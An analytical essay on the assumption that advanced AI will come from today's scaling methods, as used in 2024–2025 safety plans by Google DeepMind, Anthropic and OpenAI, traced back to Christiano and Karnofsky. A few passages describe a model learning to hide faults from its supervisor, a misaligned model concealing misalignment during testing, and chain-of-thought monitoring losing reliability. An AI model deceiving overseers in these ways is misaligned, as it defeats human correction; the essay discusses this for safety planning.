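# The assumption that advanced AI will come from today's methods in the safety plans of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

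## The 2022 idea of planning for AI built with today's methods

Paradigm continuation is the assumption that developers will keep making AI more capable mainly as they do now, by scaling up the computation and data that AI systems use through learning and search, while algorithms steadily improve. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI rely on some form of it in safety plans they published in 2024 and 2025. They pair it with approximate continuity, the assumption that there will be no large jumps in general AI abilities relative to the computation, data and research effort that go into them.

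Much safety work depends on the assumption that advanced AI will come from today's methods. If it does, researchers can test safety measures on current models and expect at least some of what they learn to apply to far more powerful successors. Otherwise, they may have spent years studying the wrong kind of machine. The developers did not originate this assumption. Paul Christiano argued for a similar one in 2016, and Holden Karnofsky turned it into a planning exercise called nearcasting in 2022.

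### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The model gains its abilities through training rather than having them programmed by hand. A training algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input most relevant to the task, such as the words that determine the meaning of a sentence.

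The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers train a network to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks.

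Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers may fine-tune it on chosen examples of good work in some field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards outputs that earn more reward. The reward can reflect what people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or come from a check on correctness, such as whether a program runs (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Reasoning models are trained further in this way to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

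The same outline was still in place in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning. Some of the training data came from other models, and Anthropic still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", which means judging which of several outputs is better.

The safety plans concern AI far more capable than these models, and two terms for it recur. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as humans. Google DeepMind's plan sets the threshold at the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effects, so a system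 could qualify as AGI for some time before it changed the world much.

### Christiano's case for "prosaic" AI

In November 2016 Christiano, a researcher in alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it), argued that his field should give priority to what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that AGI would be prosaic at more than 10%, because learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding how to think. He did not need to predict that AGI would be prosaic, because the rest of his argument was about where an hour of research would do the most good.

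Part of his answer was that work could start at once. Researchers in 2016 could already write code that might produce superhuman behaviour if run with enough computing power and tuning. They could not write code that would align the result, and he saw little reason to think that building the system would teach them how, so waiting for the details to become clear would gain them little. He also put a limit on that gain. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail, such as the large-scale architecture, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. A researcher who bets on that possibility will be right a fraction *p* of the time, so knowing the answer in advance could speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, or four if *p* is one quarter.

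Christiano also saw timing as a reason to work on prosaic AI alignment. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would be perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it came later, and he thought AI was most likely to come from prosaic methods if it arrived early. He expected some of the work to be useful even if he was wrong about the methods, since whatever AGI people built would probably use many of the same techniques.

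Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought that nobody could align an AI of this sort, and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that impossibility is very hard to establish, because it means ruling out every solution anyone might find. He added that if the claim were true, it would be urgent to show it, because developers could not hope to catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, and the world would have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe. Still, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, presented a new project for the case in which future AGI systems share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

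### Karnofsky's nearcast

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. But he found it hard to say which actions would help, because an action that helps under one theory of how events will unfold may do harm under another, and harder still when the events might be decades away. In August 2022 he proposed "nearcasting", which he defined as trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise relatively similar to today's. One version of this assumption is that transformative AI comes soon and from methods like those AI companies already focus on.

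Karnofsky adapted the word "nearcasting" from "nowcasting". During election campaigns, the website FiveThirtyEight published a "Now-Cast" of who would win if the vote took place that day, which is easier to work out than who will win on election day. Karnofsky thought it was a stretch to imagine transformative AI arriving that day, so he assumed instead that the world would not have changed much by the time it came.

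He claimed three benefits for the exercise and called all of them speculative. First, a nearcast gives planners a starting point. Once they know what they would do in a familiar world, they can ask how the real future is likely to differ and adjust. Second, it directs attention to the cases with the highest stakes. If transformative AI comes early, the world will have changed little and people will have the least time to react, so plans made in advance are most valuable. Third, planners who repeat the exercise every few years can see how their conclusions change, which gives them rough feedback, though he would not go as far as calling it "good".

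The argument from stakes is the most substantial of these, and it concerns the value of preparing. It can justify planning around today's methods even for someone who thinks a different route to transformative AI is more likely, but it is not evidence that today's methods will suffice.

His main reservation was that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. The most impressive human knowledge has relied heavily on observation and experiment, and he expected nearcasts to deserve far less trust than good natural science and parts of them to look silly in hindsight. He went ahead anyway. He did not consider the record of earlier futurists decisive, because they had seldom put numbers on their predictions, as good forecasters now do. He also thought that some features of the future are easier to foresee than others. For example, one can reasonably predict a rise in average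 global temperature over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

One reader of the proposal objected that the word "nearcast" sounds like "forecast" and so gives the exercise undeserved credibility, especially when later essays use the word without explaining it. Nowcasts in elections and meteorology have a track record and frequent feedback, the reader wrote, but nearcasts of transformative AI have neither. The reader suggested calling the method "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection to the name seems right, because an election nowcast can be checked against new polls and soon against the vote, while a nearcast about transformative AI can't be checked in a comparable way until the event itself. People working from the same scenario can also reach very different estimates. Two people who later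 worked through Karnofsky's own scenario put the chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and 56%.

### The company called Magma

In the follow-up essay of 29 August, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) returned to the scenario and asked what a fictional AI company, Magma, should do. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, specifically something close to what Karnofsky calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". For the sake of safety, it can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would without much risk that a less careful competitor will deploy something similar in the meantime, either because Magma is well ahead or because its closest rivals are about as cautious. According to a footnote in the next essay of the series, *Nearcast-based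 deployment problem analysis*, the whole scenario can last longer than this window, since Magma may keep its lead for longer.

Otherwise little has changed. AI has many new commercial uses, but it does not yet fully automate science, and the world economy is not growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual rate. Researchers still understand little of what goes on inside a model. The setting allows for technical progress, including new architectures that improve on the transformer, provided that models still gain their abilities by "trial and error". Karnofsky used the phrase loosely, because each trial also yields information about how to adjust the weights so that the model does better on similar inputs. He therefore counted a model as built with "today's methods" if it learned in this way, even if much else about it was new.

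The training method comes from Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague. Earlier in 2022 Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, had described "human feedback on diverse tasks" as the most straightforward route she could imagine that needed very little innovation. In her story Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a desk with a computer. Alex's input is an image of the screen and its output is a keystroke. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, and then to imitate what a person would do in a given situation. After that comes reinforcement learning in episodes, each of them a long string of observations, actions and occasional rewards. The algorithm pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards still to come in the episode:

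r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here each r is the reward at one step, and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The tasks range from olympiad mathematics and strategy games to writing software and giving business advice. People judge much of the work, but they can rely on a game score or a compiler where that gives a more accurate result. Companies had already used all these techniques to train leading models. Alex differed in the variety and difficulty of its tasks and in the scale of its data and network. Cotra excluded feedback on a model's internal computation from her baseline, along with advanced schemes in which AI helps human supervisors keep up with what they are supervising, because nobody had yet used either kind of method successfully on a leading model.

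Cotra's account still describes training well. Her sequence of prediction, then imitation, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of human and automatic rewards is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two of her simplifications fit less well. Alex learns in one giant run from scratch, with a fairly clean break between laboratory and deployment, whereas developers now run overlapping stages and keep fine-tuning their models after release, which is nearer to what Cotra said she really expected. The resemblance does not settle whether the method can produce transformative AI. Cotra used "HFDT scales far" for the assumption that larger models and harder tasks would be enough, with no change in the overall training strategy. She thought this plausible enough to examine but did not defend it.

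Karnofsky could say something definite about safety because the setting was this specific. If a model learns from whatever looks good to its supervisor, then a supervisor who misses a hidden fault in the model's code will reward the model for hiding it. The remedies he discussed address that mechanism. For example, Magma could break the code into pieces small enough to check, have other AI systems look for the deception, or examine the model's internal state for signs of dishonesty. This advice would be much less useful to a company whose AI did not learn from rewards.

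### A supposition that implied a sudden change

Karnofsky presented the premise as a condition of his analysis and said he planned to consider later in the series what would change if transformative AI took longer and was less likely to come simply from current techniques. The next two essays kept the premise. Cotra also made clear that her scenario differed from her main forecast, in which abilities would grow more slowly and models would learn a great deal from years of deployment. She put the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years at somewhat above 5%, and thought that the sooner it came, the more likely it was to follow a route like Alex's.

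Karnofsky also pointed out that if transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it does today, the change must be extremely fast. He named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ from the scenario, though he still expected a much faster transition than most people imagine. He kept the sudden version because it is easier to think about. It involves a few momentous decisions, such as whether to deploy one very powerful system. In a gradual transition, a company might instead be deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a model slightly more capable, and slightly more dangerous, than the last.

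In their plans, the developers assume that advanced AI will come from today's methods and that its abilities will grow without large jumps. The 2022 scenario combined the same methods with an abrupt transformation of the world, and Karnofsky listed "big, fast jumps in capability" among the uncertainties that mattered most to whether Magma would succeed. Gradual progress doesn't follow from the use of today's methods, so a developer who also assumes it has to argue for it separately.

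## How the three developers state the assumption

Four documents from 2024 and 2025 make the assumption, but they differ in how far they commit anyone to it. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote two of them as personal essays. OpenAI published another as an unsigned statement of principles. The fourth, a long research paper from Google DeepMind, is the only one that defines and argues for both paradigm continuation and approximate continuity.

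### Bowman's checklist

Bowman leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic. In September 2024 he published *The Checklist*, his best guess at the goals that Anthropic or a developer in a similar position would have to meet for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He drew heavily on discussions with colleagues and had the company's permission to share it. But he wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that most people there would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

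Bowman began with seven assumptions. The first two are that broadly human-level AI is possible and that human level is not an upper limit. The third is that such AI, if possible, will probably arrive this decade, and the fourth is that it could then speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow within months or years. The last three are that careless use of powerful AI could be extraordinarily destructive, that many of these systems will be able to pursue large goals on their own for long stretches, and that steering them will take real effort, and more as they become more powerful. He called all seven "plausible enough to be worth taking seriously when making plans", though he called none of them certain.

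Bowman used "transformative AI" to mean AI that could replace a human in every job that people can do remotely, including AI research. Karnofsky had defined the term by the effect such AI has on the world, so Bowman's threshold is easier to test, and a system might cross it earlier.

Bowman's assumption about timing comes closest to a nearcast. He expected transformative AI to arrive in a business, policy and cultural setting "not wildly different from today", much as Karnofsky supposed a world otherwise similar to the present one. This assumption concerns the world around the technology, and Bowman did not list the survival of today's methods among his assumptions. He took it for granted in the work he recommended, such as better fine-tuning and better tests of trained models, but he also allowed that the methods might change. He thought Anthropic could lose its place among the leading developers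 in several ways, including missing "a transformative paradigm shift" or botching a large training run, and that it would then lose most of its chance to contribute to safety.

He was more explicit about gradual progress, though only up to a point. He divided the future into three "chapters" by what Anthropic's best models could do: before transformative AI, during its early period, and after models become broadly superhuman. He acknowledged that this structure assumes risk and ability rise together fairly predictably, and he took the individual goals more seriously than the chapters. He expected the middle period to begin gradually, with no clear starting point, but wrote that it might end abruptly if AI-assisted research set off an explosion in AI abilities.

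### OpenAI's change of view and the dispute over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected the first AGI to be one in a series of systems that each do somewhat more than the last.

OpenAI reasoned that if AGI arrives in a single leap, developers can only rehearse for that moment, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. But if each system is somewhat more useful than the last, developers can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe. In that case, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI therefore follows a policy of "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and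 applies the lessons to the next one.

OpenAI made no comparable claim that today's methods will last. It described models that reason in a written chain of thought as a "new paradigm", whereas Google DeepMind placed them on the same spectrum as chatbots, within the existing paradigm. OpenAI also warned that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It seems to have expected the methods to change while AI's usefulness kept rising steadily.

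OpenAI put no probability on its view. It expected AGI's transformative impact to start "within a few years" and said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might misuse it. Six years later it presented that decision as an example of the older outlook, in which a discontinuous world calls for heavy caution.

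Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in discussions about how to release GPT-2. He accused the company of rewriting its history, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that this approach was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said none of the decision had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also worried that the company was creating a burden of proof under which people with concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop it from releasing more models. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

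OpenAI appears to have reworded the disputed passage early on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted a different version in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*:

| | Version that Mowshowitz quoted | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| How the older view treats today's systems | with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
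| What OpenAI did with GPT-2 | "we didn't release the model" | "we initially didn't release the model" |

Mowshowitz most likely copied the text before OpenAI edited it. Nolan quoted "outsized caution" on 7 March, so OpenAI made that change in the first week of the month. The word "initially" makes the sentence more accurate, because OpenAI released a partial version of GPT-2 and then the full one months later. "Outsized" is perhaps slightly milder than "disproportionate". Neither edit addresses Brundage's main complaint, because OpenAI still attributes its caution to a belief in sudden AGI.

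Brundage's account of what happened is more convincing. Releasing a model in steps while watching for misuse is close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment, whatever its staff believed about AGI at the time. On motives, it is his word against the company's, though he was in the discussions. As Nolan reported it, Brundage objected to OpenAI treating the gradual view of progress as a reason to be less careful, not to the view itself. It isn't obviously such a reason, since a developer can expect small steps and still want to examine each one closely before taking the next.

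Two other critics did doubt that the steps would be small. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He added that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from what it had released before. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the time being, with suitable precautions, but GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 had each felt to him like a discontinuity. He argued that the policy is good only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

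### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) gives the fullest statement of the assumption. It describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from doing harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. Its 30 authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, present the approach as the company's own. They call it a research agenda with many problems still open, and they expect to revise it. They use AGI at the top-1% level given earlier as an illustration.

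They list five "core assumptions":

- **Current paradigm continuation:** developers will go on building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
- **No human ceiling:** AI abilities will not stop advancing when they match those of the most capable humans.
- **Uncertain timelines:** nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and it may be soon.
- **Potential for accelerating improvement:** AI that automates research could speed up progress, and the better AI that results could speed it up further.
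- **Approximate continuity:** AI abilities will make no large jumps if computation and research effort increase continuously.

The company assumes superhuman ability, early arrival and accelerating progress so that its plan covers those possibilities. Paradigm continuation and approximate continuity instead narrow the plan, because they let the company leave out AI built in some other way and AI that leaps far ahead of its predecessors. A developer that prepares for AGI by 2030 and gets it in 2045 has hurried more than it needed to, but one that prepares for today's methods and meets different ones may have the wrong safeguards. Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate after a paradigm shift.

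It is therefore odd that paradigm continuation is not among the four background assumptions listed in the summary at the front of the paper. The summary mentions the current paradigm only in passing, to qualify the claim that AI is not limited to human-level ability. Nearby, the paper does state its focus on foundation models that learn by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. Someone who read only the summary would learn what kind of AI the plan is for, but could easily miss that paradigm continuation is a separate prediction, with its own evidence and its own ways of being wrong.

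Shah and colleagues find it "plausible" that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They see "solid evidence" for paradigm continuation, but they acknowledge "the extreme difficulty of predicting the future" and describe one part of the case, the lack of any mature rival to the current paradigm, as "not decisive". They call the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust". They give no probability for paradigm continuation or approximate continuity. Their evidence on the current paradigm covers the five years to 2030, although they expect the paradigm to last longer.

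### A difference in degree

Bowman returned to the subject in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. He thought developers were plausibly within a couple of years of models that could automate much of AI research, and that a thorough science of alignment was unlikely to be ready by then. He proposed that they train early AGI much as they train models now and check it for misalignment with many largely independent methods. If a check found warning signs, they would look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

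He based this partly on the view that present systems have few or no deep, consistent limitations that would in principle keep them from working as human-level autonomous researchers. He expected the gap between them and systems that can do such work to be "more a difference in degree than a difference in kind". He thought it plausible that "basically similar means" could align early AGI about as well as current models, because existing methods had so far aligned models well enough for wide release without revealing any deep divergence from what their developers intended.

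The later essay relies on the assumption more than *The Checklist* does. Bowman used a familiar setting in *The Checklist* to decide what work should come first, but in the later essay he used the similarity between present and future systems as a reason to think that a particular way of aligning them would succeed. If future systems differed in kind, the good record of current models would be much weaker evidence about them. He limited the claim to AI at roughly the level of human experts, and expected the approach to start failing with systems that reason far better than people do.

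He again wrote that the opinions were his own. But he reported that the hypothesis behind the approach had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research and that the company was hiring for it, so the essay is also evidence of what Anthropic does.

| Document | Status | Claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, *The Checklist*, September 2024 | Personal view, shared with Anthropic's permission | Transformative AI this decade, in a setting "not wildly different from today" | "Probably"; no assumption is certain |
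| OpenAI, March 2025 | Company statement of principles | The first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems | Stated as the company's view, with an admission that it may be wrong |
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Company research agenda | The current paradigm stays dominant, and general abilities make no large jumps relative to inputs | "Solid evidence" for the paradigm; "relatively robust" evidence for continuity |
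| *Putting up Bumpers*, 2025 | Personal view that reflects part of Anthropic's research programme | Early AGI will differ from today's systems more in degree than in kind | "We expect" |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that progress is continuous, but they measure it differently. OpenAI compares each system with the one before it. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues compare abilities with inputs (computation, data and research effort) and set no limit on how fast abilities may grow in calendar time. If automated researchers did three years' work in three months, a very large gain in ability over those months could still count as continuous for Google DeepMind, because research effort had grown as well. But a company that released one model before those months and another after them might learn little about the second from people's experience with the first. Google DeepMind's assumption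 can therefore hold even when OpenAI's policy of learning from each release works poorly.

### Whether the idea came from nearcasting

The developers' premise resembles Karnofsky's scenario, but there is little direct evidence that they took it from him.

Shah and colleagues do not cite Karnofsky, but they cite four works by Cotra, mainly on when transformative AI might arrive and how quickly progress might accelerate. One of the four, *Without specific countermeasures*, is the source of Karnofsky's fictional company and its training method, but they cite it for the point that a misaligned model may have a reason to hide its misalignment during testing. They also cite seven works by Christiano, including his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds but not his 2016 argument for working on prosaic AI. They rely on the 2018 essay, together with a survey of arguments by Katja Grace, when they reject specific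 proposals for how sudden jumps could arise.

Google DeepMind says that the discussion in its safety plan is most similar to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in 2023. It contrasts this discussion with the approach that Jan Leike and colleagues set out for OpenAI in 2022, which centred on automating alignment research. Google DeepMind also wants to automate such research when that becomes feasible, but as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main goal.

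OpenAI credits no outside author with its change of view. Bowman names neither Karnofsky nor Cotra in *The Checklist*, but he says that most of the ideas came from outside Anthropic and that he had absorbed more writings than he could credit or keep track of. Karnofsky may have influenced him, but these remarks are not evidence that he did.

The evidence is better for the later essay, *Putting up Bumpers*. In the acknowledgments, Bowman thanks people for discussions that informed it, naming Karnofsky first. He also thanks Rohin Shah, lead author on Google DeepMind's paper, and Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on superhuman AI until he left in 2024. So Bowman had talked with people who shaped the safety plans of all three developers, though he does not say there which ideas came from whom.

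Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he had joined about six months earlier and his job was to advise the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI. Much of that work concerned the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic ties its safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous abilities. He therefore joined after *The Checklist* was published and before *Putting up Bumpers* was. He is also married to Anthropic's president, one of its founders, so his contact with the company may have begun before the job.

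This evidence makes some influence on Bowman's 2025 essay likely and an influence on *The Checklist* possible. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only evidence of influence is the resemblance, which has a simpler explanation. All three companies build AI by scaling up learning systems and have to plan for the next model they will train, so they could hardly avoid considering the case in which their own methods succeed. Christiano had also argued for preparing for that case six years before Karnofsky named the exercise.

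### From a supposition to a forecast

In their documents, the developers treat the assumption differently from Karnofsky, who could suppose that advanced AI will come from today's methods without thinking it likely.

In *The Checklist*, Bowman offered his assumptions as things worth planning for, as Karnofsky had, but worded the one about timing as a prediction. OpenAI went further and said it now believes AGI will develop gradually. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman expected future systems to resemble current ones and inferred from this which alignment methods could work.

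Shah and colleagues focus on the current paradigm partly because they believe it is the most plausible route to highly capable AI in the foreseeable future. They also do so "as a matter of pragmatism", because nobody can design an effective way to reduce risks without a basic model of how developers will build the AI.

Part of this shift reflects a change in when people expected advanced AI to arrive. When Karnofsky wrote, arrival within a few years was unlikely even by the estimates of Cotra, whose median for transformative AI was then 2040. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI expected the effects of AGI to begin within a few years, and Bowman thought AI research might be automated about as soon. Karnofsky had chosen the case of early arrival for its stakes, but by then it was roughly what these developers expected.

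Unlike a supposition, a forecast needs evidence that it is likely to come true. Karnofsky's scenario could be useful even if it never came true, provided that planners learned something from thinking it through. Similarly, the pragmatic reason that Shah and colleagues give justifies having a plan for AI built with today's methods, however likely such AI is. It doesn't justify expecting those methods to last or leaving other kinds of AI out of the plan. To support those conclusions, Shah and colleagues have to rely on evidence about computation, data, algorithms and the state of rival approaches.

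## What counts as the current paradigm and why it is expected to keep working

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas:

- Scaling up computation and data is important.
- Learning and search are the main ways of turning computation and data into abilities.
- Better algorithms get more learning and search out of the same computation and data.

Search means trying out many possible moves or answers and keeping the best. Their two main examples are the large language model and the kind of system that mastered the board game go in 2016, in which a trained network guided a search through possible moves. They also count what is built around a model, such as software that lets it call other programs or work as an agent.

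They name two kinds of AI that would prove the assumption wrong if either came to dominate. One makes minimal use of learning, like the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules. The other is mind uploading, in which software reproduces a particular person's brain.

### What the broad definition leaves open

Both examples are far from anything the leading developers are building, and the definition covers a wide range of possible AI. A developer could drop the transformer, build models that keep learning after release, or have them reason in numbers instead of words, and would still be scaling up learning and search. Karnofsky's definition in 2022 was about as broad, since it included any model that learned by "trial and error".

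An assumption this broad is likely to stay true, but it supports fewer conclusions than a narrower one would. Shah and colleagues can still infer that developers will need accurate judgements of what their AI does, even where people cannot judge it unaided, because a system that learns or searches needs some signal of which actions are good. Many safety methods depend on more specific features of models, and evidence that scaling will keep working is not evidence that models will keep those features. For example, reading a model's chain of thought helps only if the model does its hard thinking in words that people can follow, and tests before release are most informative if a model's abilities change little afterwards.

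Even when scaling works as expected, it can weaken a safety method that depends on one of the current paradigm's narrower features. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that computing power still drives progress in AI, and that over several years AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers move it to larger computers. He also reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' chains of thought, partly because better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

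### The record up to 2025

Paradigm continuation could fail if a rival approach displaced today's methods or if progress "hit a wall", which Shah and colleagues define as slowing to an indefinite crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm. They argue against the second possibility by claiming that growing inputs drove past progress, that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until 2030, and that further growth will keep producing more capable AI.

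They support the first claim partly with history. In chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods based on learning and search overtook specialised ones once researchers had enough computation. Developers acted on this pattern, and the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 4× a year between 2010 and 2024.

Researchers have also measured the relationship. A study by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as computation grows, over six orders of magnitude. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted a curve of this general kind:

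L(C) = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ

L is the loss, C is the training computation, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same proportion. Steady improvement therefore requires computation to keep multiplying, and slower growth in computation slows progress without stopping it. If growth fell from 4× a year to 2×, yearly movement along the curve would halve, because log 2 is half of log 4.

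Because lower loss is not the same as greater ability, Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, who found that a model's overall score across many benchmarks is fairly predictable from its training computation. They also cite work on search, which found that researchers could trade computation during training for computation during play at a predictable rate in board games, and that programs solved more coding problems when they sampled more candidate answers.

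Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. In image recognition, the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 network fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Anson Ho, who led that study, works at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he explains that researchers usually define better software as software that needs less computation to reach the same ability. The transformer and training models to reason at length were both new ideas, but they count as software progress under this definition because they got more from a given amount of computation. Once "algorithmic efficiency" includes every good idea of this sort,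 it is hard to imagine progress that did not come from the inputs, so the first claim is hard to prove wrong. The claim is more informative when it concerns computation and data alone, and the smooth curves are good evidence for that version.

### A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's

For the second claim, Shah and colleagues rely on *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study in which Epoch AI examined whether the computation used in training could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. That is faster than the growth of mobile phone use, which at most doubled each year in the 1980s, or of solar capacity, which grew by about half each year at its peak in the 2000s. At that pace, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (additions and multiplications). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the increase would be about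 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow. It measured computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

| Bottleneck | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
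| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the minimum time that each training step takes | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be possible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. It could say only "likely" because the low ends of its ranges for power, chips and data fall short of that target.

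The dates are consistent with 4× growth. If a run grows fourfold each year, the time *t* it takes to grow 10,000-fold is

t = log 10,000 / log 4 ≈ 6.6 years

Counted from GPT-4's release, that leads to late 2029. More efficient algorithms add to the increase. Halving the required computation every eight months multiplies efficiency by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by these efficiency gains, would then grow by 4 × 2.8, or about 11×, a year. Over the 6.6 years, efficiency would rise about 1,000-fold and effective compute about 10 million-fold.

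Even if a training run is feasible, someone must pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it. Shah and colleagues expect developers' willingness to keep spending to depend on whether scaling still brings returns with each new model. The possible reward is enormous, since wages and other payments for labour make up more than half of world output.

Their third claim, that more inputs will keep yielding more ability, has the least support. They point to the record and say it would be surprising if the pattern stopped, though they allow that it might. They call the evidence for this claim "reasonable", which is weaker than the "solid evidence" they see for the second. A single large training run can still disappoint. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had more pretraining than any earlier model, but that evaluators did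 not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in algorithms. If so, the result would fit the claim as Shah and colleagues word it, because they expect gains from computation and data "coupled with algorithmic advances".

### Training runs in late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training computation for frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020, slightly above the rate in the 2025 plan. At 5× a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years.

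This average is less informative about 2026 than it appears because developers have largely stopped disclosing how much computation they use. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it had little data on closed models since early 2025. The largest training run it listed in September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times GPT-4's, or growth of 4× a year over the 28 months between the two releases. But if no developer had exceeded Grok 4's run since, growth would have stopped for more than a year.

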